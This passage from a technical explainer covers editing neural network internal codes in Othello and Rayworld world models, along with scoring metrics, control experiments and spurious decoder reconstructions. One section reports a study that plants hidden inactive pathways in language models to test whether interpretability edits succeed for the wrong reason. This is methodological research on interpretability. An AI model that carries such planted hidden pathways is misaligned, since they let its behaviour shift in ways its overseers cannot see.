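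Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network encodes whether a piece belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. The probes had been trained to predict colour, which depends on the combination of a piece's owner and whose turn it is. A linear probe can't read that combination, just as it can't read red from the code in which red is (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

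A linear probe trained to predict "mine" and "yours" was up to 99.6% accurate. Adding the probe's direction to the code reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10, so a single addition worked as well as the earlier gradient steps.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found layers where they could read the board but not edit it. In the last two of eight layers, a linear probe was right 99.5% of the time, but edits there didn't change the predicted moves. Edits also failed in a network with only one layer. Probably too little computation remains after these layers for the network to work out new legal moves from the edited board.

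### Worlds that differ in their rules

Brodjian and colleagues kept the network the same and changed what it learned from. Every network was a transformer with eight blocks and about 25 million weights, trained on 18 million sequences from one world. They used four versions of Othello:

- *Standard*: the usual rules, under which a move flips 2.2 pieces on average.
- *Adjacent with flips*: a player can place a piece next to any of their own. Flips still happen, but only 0.27 per move.
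- *Adjacent without flips*: the same placement rule, but pieces never change colour.
- *Standard without flips*: the usual placement rule, but pieces never change colour. Every game then fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a piece's square determines its colour.

An edit changes the colour of one piece after 20 moves.

Their other world, *Rayworld*, is closer to a scene. Two discs move across a flat area in straight lines at constant speed. An observer casts 128 rays, so each frame is a line of 128 pixels. Each pixel is the brightness of the first disc its ray hits (0.4 or 0.8), or 0 if the ray hits nothing. Nearer discs cover more rays, so the frame gives some information about distance. The simulator's state has eight numbers, which are the two-dimensional position and velocity of each disc. An edit moves one disc to a random free place and leaves both velocities unchanged.

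### Three ways to write a new state

Let z be the network's code at one layer after the latest move or frame, and let s* be the state we want it to represent. Brodjian and colleagues compared three editors, fitting each to ordinary pairs of codes and states without using the outputs that edits should produce.

*Pseudoinverse injection* uses a linear probe, f(z) = Wz + b:

z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z))

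The pseudoinverse W⁺ turns a desired change in the probe's reading into the smallest change in the code that produces it. If the reading is 3c₁ + 4c₂ and we want to raise it by 5, the smallest change to (c₁, c₂) is (0.6, 0.8), since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. With α = 1, the probe reads the desired state exactly. Brodjian and colleagues also tried weaker and much stronger edits.

*Gradient steering* uses a nonlinear probe and repeats a small step 100 times:

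z ← z − η∇L(f(z), s*)

L is the probe's error relative to the desired state, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is the step size. This editor also rewrites the code at every later layer it is tested on, because attention to the unedited history could otherwise restore the old state.

The *inverse map* goes from the state to the code:

z* = g(s*)

Here g is a small neural network that learns to predict the code from the simulator's state. The edit overwrites the whole code at one layer, so it needs the complete state, including the properties that should stay the same.

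### Edit Index and Edit Fidelity

Unlike the KL divergence in Zhang's test, the *Edit Index* shows whether a prediction changed in the right way. It compares the edited prediction with the frames that should follow with and without the edit:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_old is the root-mean-square distance from the prediction to the frame without the edit, and d_new is the distance to the frame with it. Both use only the pixels that the edit should change. The index is −1 if the prediction matches the old frame on those pixels and +1 if it matches the new one.

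*Edit Fidelity* covers the whole frame:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − E_after / E_before

E_before and E_after are the distances from the new frame to the network's predictions before and after the edit. Fidelity is 1 for a perfect result, 0 if the edit leaves the distance unchanged, and negative if it makes the prediction worse.

Suppose a frame has eight pixels, and an edit moves a bright disc from pixels 2 and 3 to pixels 5 and 6. A dimmer disc at pixel 8 should stay where it is.

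| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old frame | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| New frame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Prediction after the edit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

On the four pixels that should change, the prediction is 0.2 from the new frame and 0.6 from the old one, so the Edit Index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = +0.5. Over all eight pixels, the prediction's root-mean-square error is also 0.2. If the network predicted the old frame perfectly before the edit, E_before is 0.57 and Edit Fidelity is 1 − 0.2/0.57 = 0.65. Edit Fidelity would have been 0.75 if the edit hadn't also erased the dimmer disc, a mistake that doesn't affect the Edit Index.

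If the edit had deleted the bright disc and left the dim one unchanged, the index would be 0 but fidelity would be 0.29. Brodjian and colleagues therefore require both an index of at least +0.4 and a fidelity of at least 0.25 to call an editor successful. For Othello, they apply the same formulas to move probabilities, and the index covers the squares whose legality changes.

### Readability did not predict editability

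The first three columns of numbers show the skill of linear probes on the raw inputs, on an untrained network and on the trained one. The last three show the Edit Index over 1,000 edits, at the layer and strength that gave the highest index without making the whole prediction worse. Where every setting made the whole prediction worse, they show the index at the least harmful setting.

| World | Inputs | Untrained | Trained | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
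|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent with flips | 0.888 | 0.674 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, adjacent without flips | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard without flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.305 | 0.738 | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
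| Rayworld, 8 rays and larger discs | 0.329 | 0.883 | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

Among the Othello networks, the board is easiest to read and hardest to edit in the standard game without flips. In that game, the piece on a given square always has the same colour, so a probe only has to detect which squares are occupied, and even an untrained network preserves that information. The edit places a piece of the wrong colour on a square, which never happens in training, so the network had no chance to learn how such a piece would affect the legal moves.

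The adjacent game without flips is harder to explain, because colour affects which moves are legal and the square doesn't determine a piece's colour. Changing one piece's colour still produces an impossible board, since the number of moves fixes how many pieces each player has. When Brodjian and colleagues swapped the colours of two opposing pieces to get a possible board, the inverse map scored +0.88, but both probe-based editors still failed.

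Impossible boards were only part of the problem. An inverse map fitted only to codes from step 20 also succeeded at flipping single pieces, with an index of +0.86. This map worked at step 18 but failed at step 19, when the other player was about to move. The network may encode colour differently on the two players' turns. The −0.03 in the table therefore partly reflects the difficulty of fitting one map to all steps.

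In Rayworld, Edit Fidelity is only 0.04 after pseudoinverse injection, even though the index rises from −0.93 before the edit to −0.10, which could be mistaken for partial success. The setting with the highest fidelity gives an index of −0.45 and a fidelity of 0.13. With α = 1, the probe reads the disc's new position perfectly, but the predicted disc doesn't move there, so checking only the probe would wrongly count the edit as a success.

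Whether a property can be set also depends on how it is described. In the 8-ray world, Brodjian and colleagues replaced the discs' exact coordinates with the cells of an evenly spaced 6 by 5 grid. The nonlinear probe's skill fell from 0.93 to 0.54, but the gradient steering index improved from −0.07 to +0.35. They also grouped positions that look the same to the observer, and the index rose to +0.59. Here, the less readable descriptions were easier to set. A failed edit of exact coordinates therefore doesn't show that every description of position would fail.

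### Where the edits work in the network

In standard Othello, the inverse map met both thresholds only after blocks 4 and 5. The nonlinear probe's skill kept rising, from 0.966 after block 5 to 0.976 after block 8, while the inverse map's index fell from +0.81 to +0.16. Its fidelity after block 8 was −2.08, so the edit made the prediction much worse. Hazineh and colleagues also found failures in late layers.

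Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the network gathers the board state from earlier moves, holds it in the middle layers and then turns it into predictions. To test this, they stopped later blocks from attending to earlier moves. This raised the prediction loss by only 0.013 nats when they started at block 7, compared with at least 0.258 nats when they started at block 5 or earlier. By the middle of the network, the latest move's code evidently contains most of the information needed for the prediction.

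Rayworld has no such stage. The inverse map improved the prediction at every layer, and its index rose gradually to +0.59 after block 6. When Brodjian and colleagues passed each layer's code directly to the output layer, a rough next frame was visible after block 3 and most of the frame was visible after block 5. They conclude that the inverse map writes a partly drawn next frame rather than setting an internal record of the discs' positions.

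A control experiment supports this reading. Another small network, about the size of the inverse map, was trained to draw the next frame directly from the simulator's state. It scored +0.61 on Edit Index and 0.66 on Edit Fidelity, almost the same as the inverse map's +0.59 and 0.66. The inverse map could therefore do most of the drawing itself, so its success doesn't require the Rayworld network to compute anything from a disc's position.

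The inverse map isn't just retrieving training examples, though. Averaging the codes of the ten most similar training states gave an index of +0.33. The inverse map still has considerable room for improvement. When Brodjian and colleagues ran the network on the edited world's full history and copied the resulting code into the original run, the index reached +0.91. The network can therefore use a suitable code, but the probes didn't show how to construct one.

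### What prediction requires the network to keep

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences by what each world makes necessary for prediction. A network has to keep some summary of the past, but it can discard any distinction that makes no difference to the future. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, calls the smallest sufficient summary the *causal state*. Two histories A and B belong to the same causal state if

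P(future | A, inputs) = P(future | B, inputs) for every possible set of inputs.

The inputs are future external conditions, such as the camera's viewpoint. In Othello without flips, recording a piece's colour adds nothing once the network has recorded its square. Under the standard rules, colours change often and determine which moves are legal, so working out the whole board is useful.

Even in standard Othello, the network doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often predicted all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the layer where probes could read the full board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But even then, editing the network's representation of the board changed its predictions, so it was still using that representation at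 least in part.

The theory explains less about Rayworld. In one version, discs fade towards their edges, so even small movements change the pixels. In another, five observers view the scene at once, and a nonlinear probe can read the state from the raw frames with a skill of 0.98. In both versions, different positions should lead to different future frames, so the causal state should keep nearly all positions distinct. Yet pseudoinverse injection failed, with indices of −0.09 and +0.02.

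The theory specifies which distinctions a network has to preserve, but not how to encode them. A network could keep the last few frames, from which one can calculate a disc's position and velocity, without representing the position in a form that a linear edit can change. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) also found that the world alone doesn't determine the form of the representation. The study trained transformers and recurrent networks, which update a running code at each step, to predict walks on a grid. Both predicted optimally, but only the transformers had a separate stage that isolated the information needed for prediction.

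Brodjian and colleagues tested their explanation by changing what the Rayworld network had to predict. The new network encoded a frame, then received a viewpoint and predicted the next frame from that viewpoint. Much like the decoder in the Generative Query Network, it could use only the code formed before it received the viewpoint, so that code had to work for any viewpoint.

| World and training | Pseudoinverse: Index | Fidelity | Gradient: Index | Fidelity |
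|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rays, fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| 8 rays, varying viewpoints, full history available | −0.79 | 0.00 | −0.61 | 0.01 |
| 8 rays, varying viewpoints, one code available | +0.55 | 0.41 | +0.42 | 0.37 |
| 128 rays, fixed viewpoint | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| 128 rays, varying viewpoints, one code available | +0.20 | 0.14 | +0.14 | 0.15 |

Both probe-based editors now succeeded with 8 rays, and they improved but still failed with 128. Varying the viewpoint didn't help if the network could look back at the full history after receiving the viewpoint.

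This is good evidence that training can make position easier to set, but it doesn't isolate the effect of varying the viewpoint, because the successful network also had to predict from a single code and the fixed-viewpoint networks didn't. Training a fixed-viewpoint network to predict from a single code would show how much of the improvement comes from that restriction alone.

### Whether an edit lasts

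These results concern small networks with one architecture, and the scores cover only the next move or frame. A simulator would also need to carry the edited state forward over later steps. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tests a related requirement, that changes in a network's latent code match the environment's true transitions, and concludes that current training objectives do not produce networks that meet it.

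Brodjian and colleagues' edits fade quickly. In 32 Rayworld scenes, the inverse map's index was +0.61 on the first predicted frame but −0.63 on the next. A transformer rereads the history at each step, and every earlier frame still shows the disc on its old path. To make the edit last, they calculated where the disc would have been in each earlier frame on the new path and used the inverse map to generate a new history. In their examples, the disc then stayed on its new path through a 15-step prediction. This method relies on Rayworld's motion being simple enough to calculate backwards.

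A recurrent network carries its code from step to step, so a single edit might last without a new history. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested this with two discs that could collide in a square arena. Their network had a code of 192 numbers and received the discs' positions and velocities as noisy numbers rather than pictures. Half its training examples included a sudden change in one disc's velocity.

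They built and tested each edit as follows.

1. Compare the codes of 1,024 pairs of scenes that differ only in one component of a disc's velocity at step 7.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that capture most of the differences between the paired codes.
3. Fit a linear map with a constant term from the current state and the requested velocity change to the amount to add along each direction.
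4. Edit the code once, let the network predict 12 more steps without new observations, and compare them with the simulator.

One or two directions weren't enough, but four were. Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained networks. To pass, an edited prediction had to stay within set tolerances for the changed velocity, the later path and several other measures. Each network needed a pass rate of at least 80% both with and without collisions.

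| Network | Passes without collisions | Passes with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three networks met the target, and random edits of the same size failed in all three. But some tolerances were generous. The velocity changes were 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, and the allowed error in the changed velocity was always at least 0.139, so a network could ignore the two smaller changes and still pass that part of the test. The comparison with random edits is therefore better evidence than the pass rates alone.

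The problem was worse for position. Liu and Chen moved a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, all less than its radius of 0.25. They tried this only on the three networks they had used to develop the method. The intended edits passed the basic trajectory test in all three, but so did random edits and no edit at all. Edits aimed at the wrong disc didn't give clearly different results either. The test therefore doesn't show whether position can be set.

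The velocity result also comes from networks trained on examples of sudden changes. Liu and Chen trained other networks only on ordinary motion but didn't test the four-direction edit on them. Even in the networks where the edit worked, it started the new motion, but after one step only about 2% to 3% of its effect remained in those four directions and the rest was elsewhere in the code.

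## Scoring a replacement and choosing its controls

Liu and Chen's position edits would have looked successful without random edits and an unedited run for comparison. To design a test that can fail, a researcher has to decide in advance what a correct output looks like and what else could produce it.

### Target, preservation and quality

Suppose we try to turn the red cube green in 100 scenes. Every output needs three scores.

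- *Target*: the cube is now green, not just some colour other than red.
- *Preservation*: the cube's other properties haven't changed, and neither have the other objects.
- *Quality*: the output is as good as the network's output for an unedited code. With pictures, we can compare the edited output's error against the re-rendered scene with the unedited output's error against the original scene.

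These invented results show how many of the 100 scenes pass each score:

| Edit | Target | Preservation | Quality | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Turn every object green | 99 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Push the cube's code very hard towards green | 97 | 85 | 8 | 6 |
| Replace the cube's colour block | 80 | 80 | 90 | 65 |

Replacing the colour block ranks third on each separate score, but it is the only edit that usually does what we asked. The last column has to be counted scene by scene, because with pass rates of 80, 80 and 90, anywhere from 50 to 80 could pass all three, depending on whether the failures fall in the same scenes. The exact-change score of Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish and the paired thresholds of Brodjian and colleagues for Edit Index and Edit Fidelity guard against the same problem.

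If the network's prediction errors are large, comparing its edited output with the correct one may barely register the edit. Sood and Lee (2026), in *FORCE*, faced this problem with a model that infers from the motion of four objects which pairs are joined by springs. By editing the model's numbers for a pair, they could remove a spring, change its length, copy the length from another pair or add a new spring. The model's ordinary prediction error was 1.5 to 11 times as large as the true effect of an edit. They therefore subtracted the unedited prediction from the edited one, did the same in the simulator, and took the cosine similarity of the two changes. The subtraction removes the error that both predictions share. But cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, so one in the right direction but a tenth of the right size would still get a perfect score.

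### Complete edits and selective edits

Target and preservation tend to pull against each other. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this in BERT, an early language model, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". They edited the code for whether the subject is singular or plural, and checked whether the edit also altered the number of the noun just before the blank. They used probes trained on separate data to compute three scores:

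- *Completeness* is the probability that the probe gives to the intended value after the edit.
- *Selectivity* is 1 minus the shift in the probe's probabilities for the other property, as a share of the largest possible shift.
- *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S).

For example, if the probability that our sphere is matte falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the shift is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. An edit that does nothing has completeness 0 and selectivity 1. Its reliability, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

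These are the results for three of the six methods in BERT's final layer, each at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property, using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

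No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in the last three, so a comparison at a single layer could favour either.

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them must come from setting a value instead of erasing it. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing does badly because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The erased code then matches no real input, and the probes were never trained on such codes. If they are right, it is better to give the cube a real donor's colour than to erase its colour.

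The more complete edits also changed BERT's choice of verb more. With AlterRep, accuracy fell from 98.6% to nearly zero for most edit strengths, as expected if the model now treats "boy" as plural. The selectivity scores cover only one other property, though, while editing one property in a scene of four objects with four properties each leaves fifteen to preserve. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later applied the same scores to newer language models, including Llama-3-8B.

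### The controls

Each control in the table rules out a different reason why the output might show a green cube, or fail to.

| Control | Expected result | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No edit: encode the scene and decode it again | The original scene | The decoder's ordinary errors look like effects of the edit |
| A donor with the same value, here another red cube | The cube stays red | Any transplant changes the colour |
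| A random donor | The cube takes that donor's colour | The edit produces green whatever the donor |
| A random direction of equal size | The cube stays red | Any disturbance that large turns it green |
| An edit to the sphere | The cube stays red | The output reacts to changes anywhere in the code |
| The nearest real code that has the intended properties | A green cube, with similar activity in later layers | The result depends on an unnatural code |
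| An evaluator that played no part in making the edit | It also finds a green cube | The edit only satisfies the probe that built it |

The simplest no-edit control decodes the untouched code. One can also run the full editing procedure with the recipient as its own donor, as *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) does with a language model. In a network without randomness, both versions should give the same output, so any difference points to a bug. Diffusion decoders need the same random numbers in both runs.

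*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) gives an example of a clean result. Its transformer receives three quantities, N, B and D, and the edit copies vectors from the position of D in a donor input. The answer moved towards the donor's when the donor differed in D, but not when it differed in N or B. *Readable, Faithful, Used* adds another control, a scrambled donor that contains the same 128 numbers as the real donor in a different order. This keeps the real donor's length and spread but removes its structure.

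Zhang did not compare the pushes on IRIS with pushes in random directions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by drawing five random vectors, scaling them to the length of the real steering vector, and subtracting their effects from that vector's effect.

A random direction is a fairly weak control. In a code of 256 numbers, its typical cosine with any given direction is about 1/√256, or 1/16, so a random push of length 8 moves the code only about 0.5 along the colour direction. A direction for a competing value or another property is a harder test. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires that steering along a concept's direction (such as Paris) favours that concept over a rival (such as Tokyo), that steering along the rival's direction reverses the effect, and that random directions don't produce it.

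Controls also need an image quality score, because a control that breaks the picture isn't a fair comparison for an edit that leaves it intact. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), swapping randomly chosen components of an image generator rarely changed the intended attribute, but swapping many of them could break the picture.

Sood and Lee made the same edit to the wrong pair of objects and scored it against the true result for the right pair. They also tried a rule that pushes the named pair in a plausible direction without using a model. They stated in advance how each control should come out.

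| | Remove spring | Change length | Copy length | Add spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended edit | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Edit to the wrong pair | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Plausible push, no model | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The intended edits beat both controls in every column, but for changing a spring's length, correctly guessing which way the objects will move is enough to get most of the score. In another control, a simple statistic of the distance between two objects identified the connected pairs at least as well as the learned code, so Sood and Lee do not claim that their model discovers relations from video.

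Researchers should fix the layer, the strength of the edit and the evaluator before the final test. Sood and Lee held back 800 clips from new simulations until they had settled their method. They scored between 0.19 and 0.37 on those clips, similar to their earlier scores.

### A worked case: removing one slot

The BAIZ Team (2026), in *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning*, used both an irrelevant object and a random slot as controls. They trained eight object slots on top of the frozen video encoder V-JEPA 2, using object labels. They also trained a small readout to answer a yes-or-no question about how a physical scene will turn out. They then masked one slot at a time in 800 test videos. The correct answer was yes for 379 videos and no for 421.

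| Slot masked | Mean change in logit | Mean absolute change | Correct yes answers | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 277 | 124 | 71.8% |
| Target object | +0.49 | 0.68 | 325 | 240 | 63.3% |
| Irrelevant object | −0.08 | 0.17 | 262 | 116 | 70.9% |
| Random slot | +0.02 | 0.09 | 279 | 127 | 71.6% |

Masking the target moved the prediction almost four times as far as masking an irrelevant object, so the readout depends more on the target's slot. Masking a random slot had the smallest effect, perhaps because some slots are empty. A random slot is therefore an easier control to beat than an irrelevant object.

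How far a prediction moves doesn't show whether it got better or worse. Removing the target moved predictions mostly towards yes, whatever the correct answer. Correct yes answers rose from 277 to 325, but false alarms also rose, from 124 to 240, so counting only correct yes answers would make the removal seem to help.

Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a general bias towards yes rather than from lost information. The AUROC can separate the two because it measures how often the model ranks a random yes video above a random no video, which doesn't change if the same amount is added to every logit. It fell from 0.796 to 0.739 without the target, and to 0.783 without an irrelevant object. The target's slot contained useful information, but its absence also seems to have made the readout answer yes more often.

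In two other tests, the control edits produced much more of the effect. On questions about CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, masking the relevant object lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points and masking an irrelevant one lowered it by 2.8. The model also has a separate code for each pair of objects. Removing the pair in contact lowered the AUROC for predicting contact by 0.0145, and removing a pair not in contact lowered it by 0.0115. The BAIZ Team conclude that pair codes hold pair-specific information, but removing the wrong pair caused about four fifths as much loss as removing the right one.

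A more specific test would replace the target's slot with one from a video where the same object moves differently, then check whether the answer changes to the one the simulator gives for the combined scene.

### Codes that no picture produces

The shift towards yes may be a reaction to an unfamiliar code. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily edits produce such codes. Suppose all real codes lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number of the real code (1, 0) with the second number of the real code (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The paper proves that swapping single numbers between enough pairs of real codes produces a code outside the set of real codes, unless that set is a box aligned with the axes.

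Such codes can be harmless. In Rayworld, Brodjian and colleagues' inverse map explained only 32% to 58% of the variance in the real codes, but its edits still worked in every version. Much of the variance it missed evidently has little effect on the prediction.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* also gives a small example of a harmful edit, in which we can call the two classes green and red. The code has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

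- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "green" if the units sum to more than 0. There are two real green codes and two real red ones. The edit adds the average green code minus the average red code, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each red code.

| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
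| Green: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Green |
| Green: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Green |
| Red: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Red |
| Red: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Red |
| First red code, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Green |
| Second red code, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Green |

Both edits give the right answer, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every real code. Its success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises green. The paper also extends the example to show that such an edit can look harmless in one context and give a completely different answer in another, which is a reason to test the same edit in many recipient scenes.

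The real code nearest to an edited code may not have the intended properties. In the example, the first edited code, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), is 0.87 from each of the two green codes and also from the red code it came from, so the search should cover only codes with the intended properties. Either green code then gives the answer "green", as the edit does, so the problem shows up when comparing the units but not when comparing the answers. Averaging real codes is not a substitute for this search, because the midpoint of the two green codes, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives "red".

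*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested ways of detecting such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. The researchers could switch them off after an edit to find out which successes had depended on them.

Distance from the nearest real code was a poor way to detect successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. These successes tended to be closer to real codes than genuine successes were, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision.

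A test on later layers worked better. It limits each later unit to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The AUROC was at least 0.82 when a pathway drove units outside their normal range, but it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

How researchers choose an edit also matters. Some methods search for the direction that best produces the desired answers. On the same task, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes ran through planted pathways visible in single units. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary edits depended on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring for simple replacements, but the check for out-of-range activity caught at most 2.6% of cases in which each unit stayed within its range. These results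 also come from language models, and nobody has yet planted such pathways in a scene network.

With rendered scenes, one can compare the later activity directly with that of the re-rendered picture.

### Decoders that fill in what the code lacks

A strong decoder can turn a poor code into a convincing picture because it has learned what scenes usually look like. The clearest evidence comes from attempts to reconstruct what people see from brain scans, where a model translates brain activity into a code and an image generator draws it. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that use text-to-image diffusion models. Both captured the content of the pictures in the dataset they were developed for.

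Shirakawa and colleagues then used a dataset designed to avoid overlap between training and test pictures. The diffusion models' outputs still looked realistic but matched the originals much less well. The models drew realistic scenes even when people had viewed simple geometric shapes. An older, simpler method remained faithful on both datasets. The geometric shapes exposed the problem because the models couldn't reconstruct them from knowledge of typical photographs.

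Shirakawa and colleagues also shuffled the brain data so that it no longer matched the pictures. One method still gave convincing results when they generated five images for each picture and kept the one most similar to it. Choosing the best of several outputs can therefore make a method appear to succeed even when the code contains nothing relevant.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that realism can't distinguish genuine reconstructions from spurious ones, since both look equally realistic. A better test is to use the reconstruction to identify the original among 100 candidates. The paper puts the success rate at about 90% for a genuine reconstruction and 1% for a spurious one, if the task is hard enough. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) adds that candidates from different categories make the task too easy, because the category alone is enough to identify the original. For our table, the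 candidates should be scenes that differ from the intended one in a single property.

Slot models carry the same risk. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) warns that powerful decoders may ignore the slots. In *Slot-RAE* (2026), enlarging a diffusion decoder helped at first, then brought diminishing returns. The paper hypothesises that the largest decoders memorised typical layouts instead of relying on the slots.

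Suppose nine in ten cylinders in the training scenes were green. We put a green donor's colour into a red cylinder, and the decoder draws a green cylinder in 92 of 100 scenes. With a scrambled donor, it still draws a green one in 88, so the donor's colour accounts for very little of the apparent success. A purple donor is a much better test because purple cylinders are rare in training, so the decoder's bias towards green would lower the score.

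If the purple edit fails, the decoder may have drawn the wrong object from a correct code, as may have happened when the Generative Query Network drew red cylinders instead of red spheres. To check, one can train a small, weaker decoder on the same frozen, unedited codes, confirm that it draws ordinary purple objects correctly, and then give it the edited code. If it draws a purple cylinder, the edited code contained the colour and the strong decoder didn't use it. If only the strong decoder draws the intended object, it may have filled in what the edit left out.

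### A checklist for published results

1. Did the researchers specify the correct output before the edit, including where a transferred object should appear?
2. Do they report target, preservation and quality, and how many scenes pass all three?
3. How many scenes did they exclude, and did they keep the best of several outputs?
4. Does a donor with the same value leave the property alone, and does a random donor bring its own value?
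5. Does the edit beat random and wrong-property edits of the same size, and the same edit to an irrelevant object?
6. Did they choose the layer and strength on other scenes, and judge the result with an evaluator that played no part in the edit?
7. Does a real code with the intended properties produce the same output and similar activity in later layers?
8. Does the edit still work for an atypical target or with a weaker decoder?

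## What a success or a failure allows one to conclude

Suppose an edit passes every check on that list. We copy the colour part of a green cylinder's code into the code of our red cube, the decoder draws a green cube in nearly every test scene, and none of the controls has the same effect. We can then conclude that changing this part of the code is enough to change the colour in the output, in this network and on scenes like these. Claims that a code "captures" or "represents" colour usually go further than that.

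### What a success leaves open

The network may also store the colour somewhere else. Suppose two numbers in the code, a and b, are both +1 for a red cube and −1 for a green one. The decoder draws the cube red if 3a + b is positive and green if it is negative.

| Edit to the red cube's code | a | b | 3a + b | Colour drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | Red |
| Change a | −1 | 1 | −2 | Green |
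| Change b | 1 | −1 | 2 | Red |
| Change both | −1 | −1 | −4 | Green |

Changing a succeeds in making the decoder draw a red cube green, even though b still contains the old colour. If another part of the network uses b to answer questions about the cube, it will still answer "red".

An edit may also work on a part of the code that the network hardly uses in normal operation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for where the language model Llama-3.1-8B stores the carried 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry value (0) from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. They trained a linear map to find a two-dimensional part of the code where such edits work, then deleted that part. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before the deletion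 and an average of 99.12% after deleting random parts of the same size. Addition evidently doesn't depend much on that part, but the model may still normally use it, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

Finally, the edited part may encode something that matches our concept only in the scenes we tested. Under a white lamp, a cube's surface colour and its apparent colour are the same, so an edit can't show which of them the code contains. A white cube under a green lamp would distinguish them, because it looks green. The Othello networks are a real example, since they encode whether a piece is "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. When black is about to move, setting a piece to "mine" has the same effect as setting it to black, but on white's turn it would make the piece white.

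### Finding out why an edit failed

A failed edit has more possible explanations than a successful one. With rendered scenes, one can first run the network on a picture in which the cube really is green. If the output isn't green, either the encoder has lost the colour or the rest of the network doesn't use it, and a probe can help tell which. If the output is green, the network can use the colour, so the edit must have put the wrong values in the code or changed the wrong part of it.

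| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
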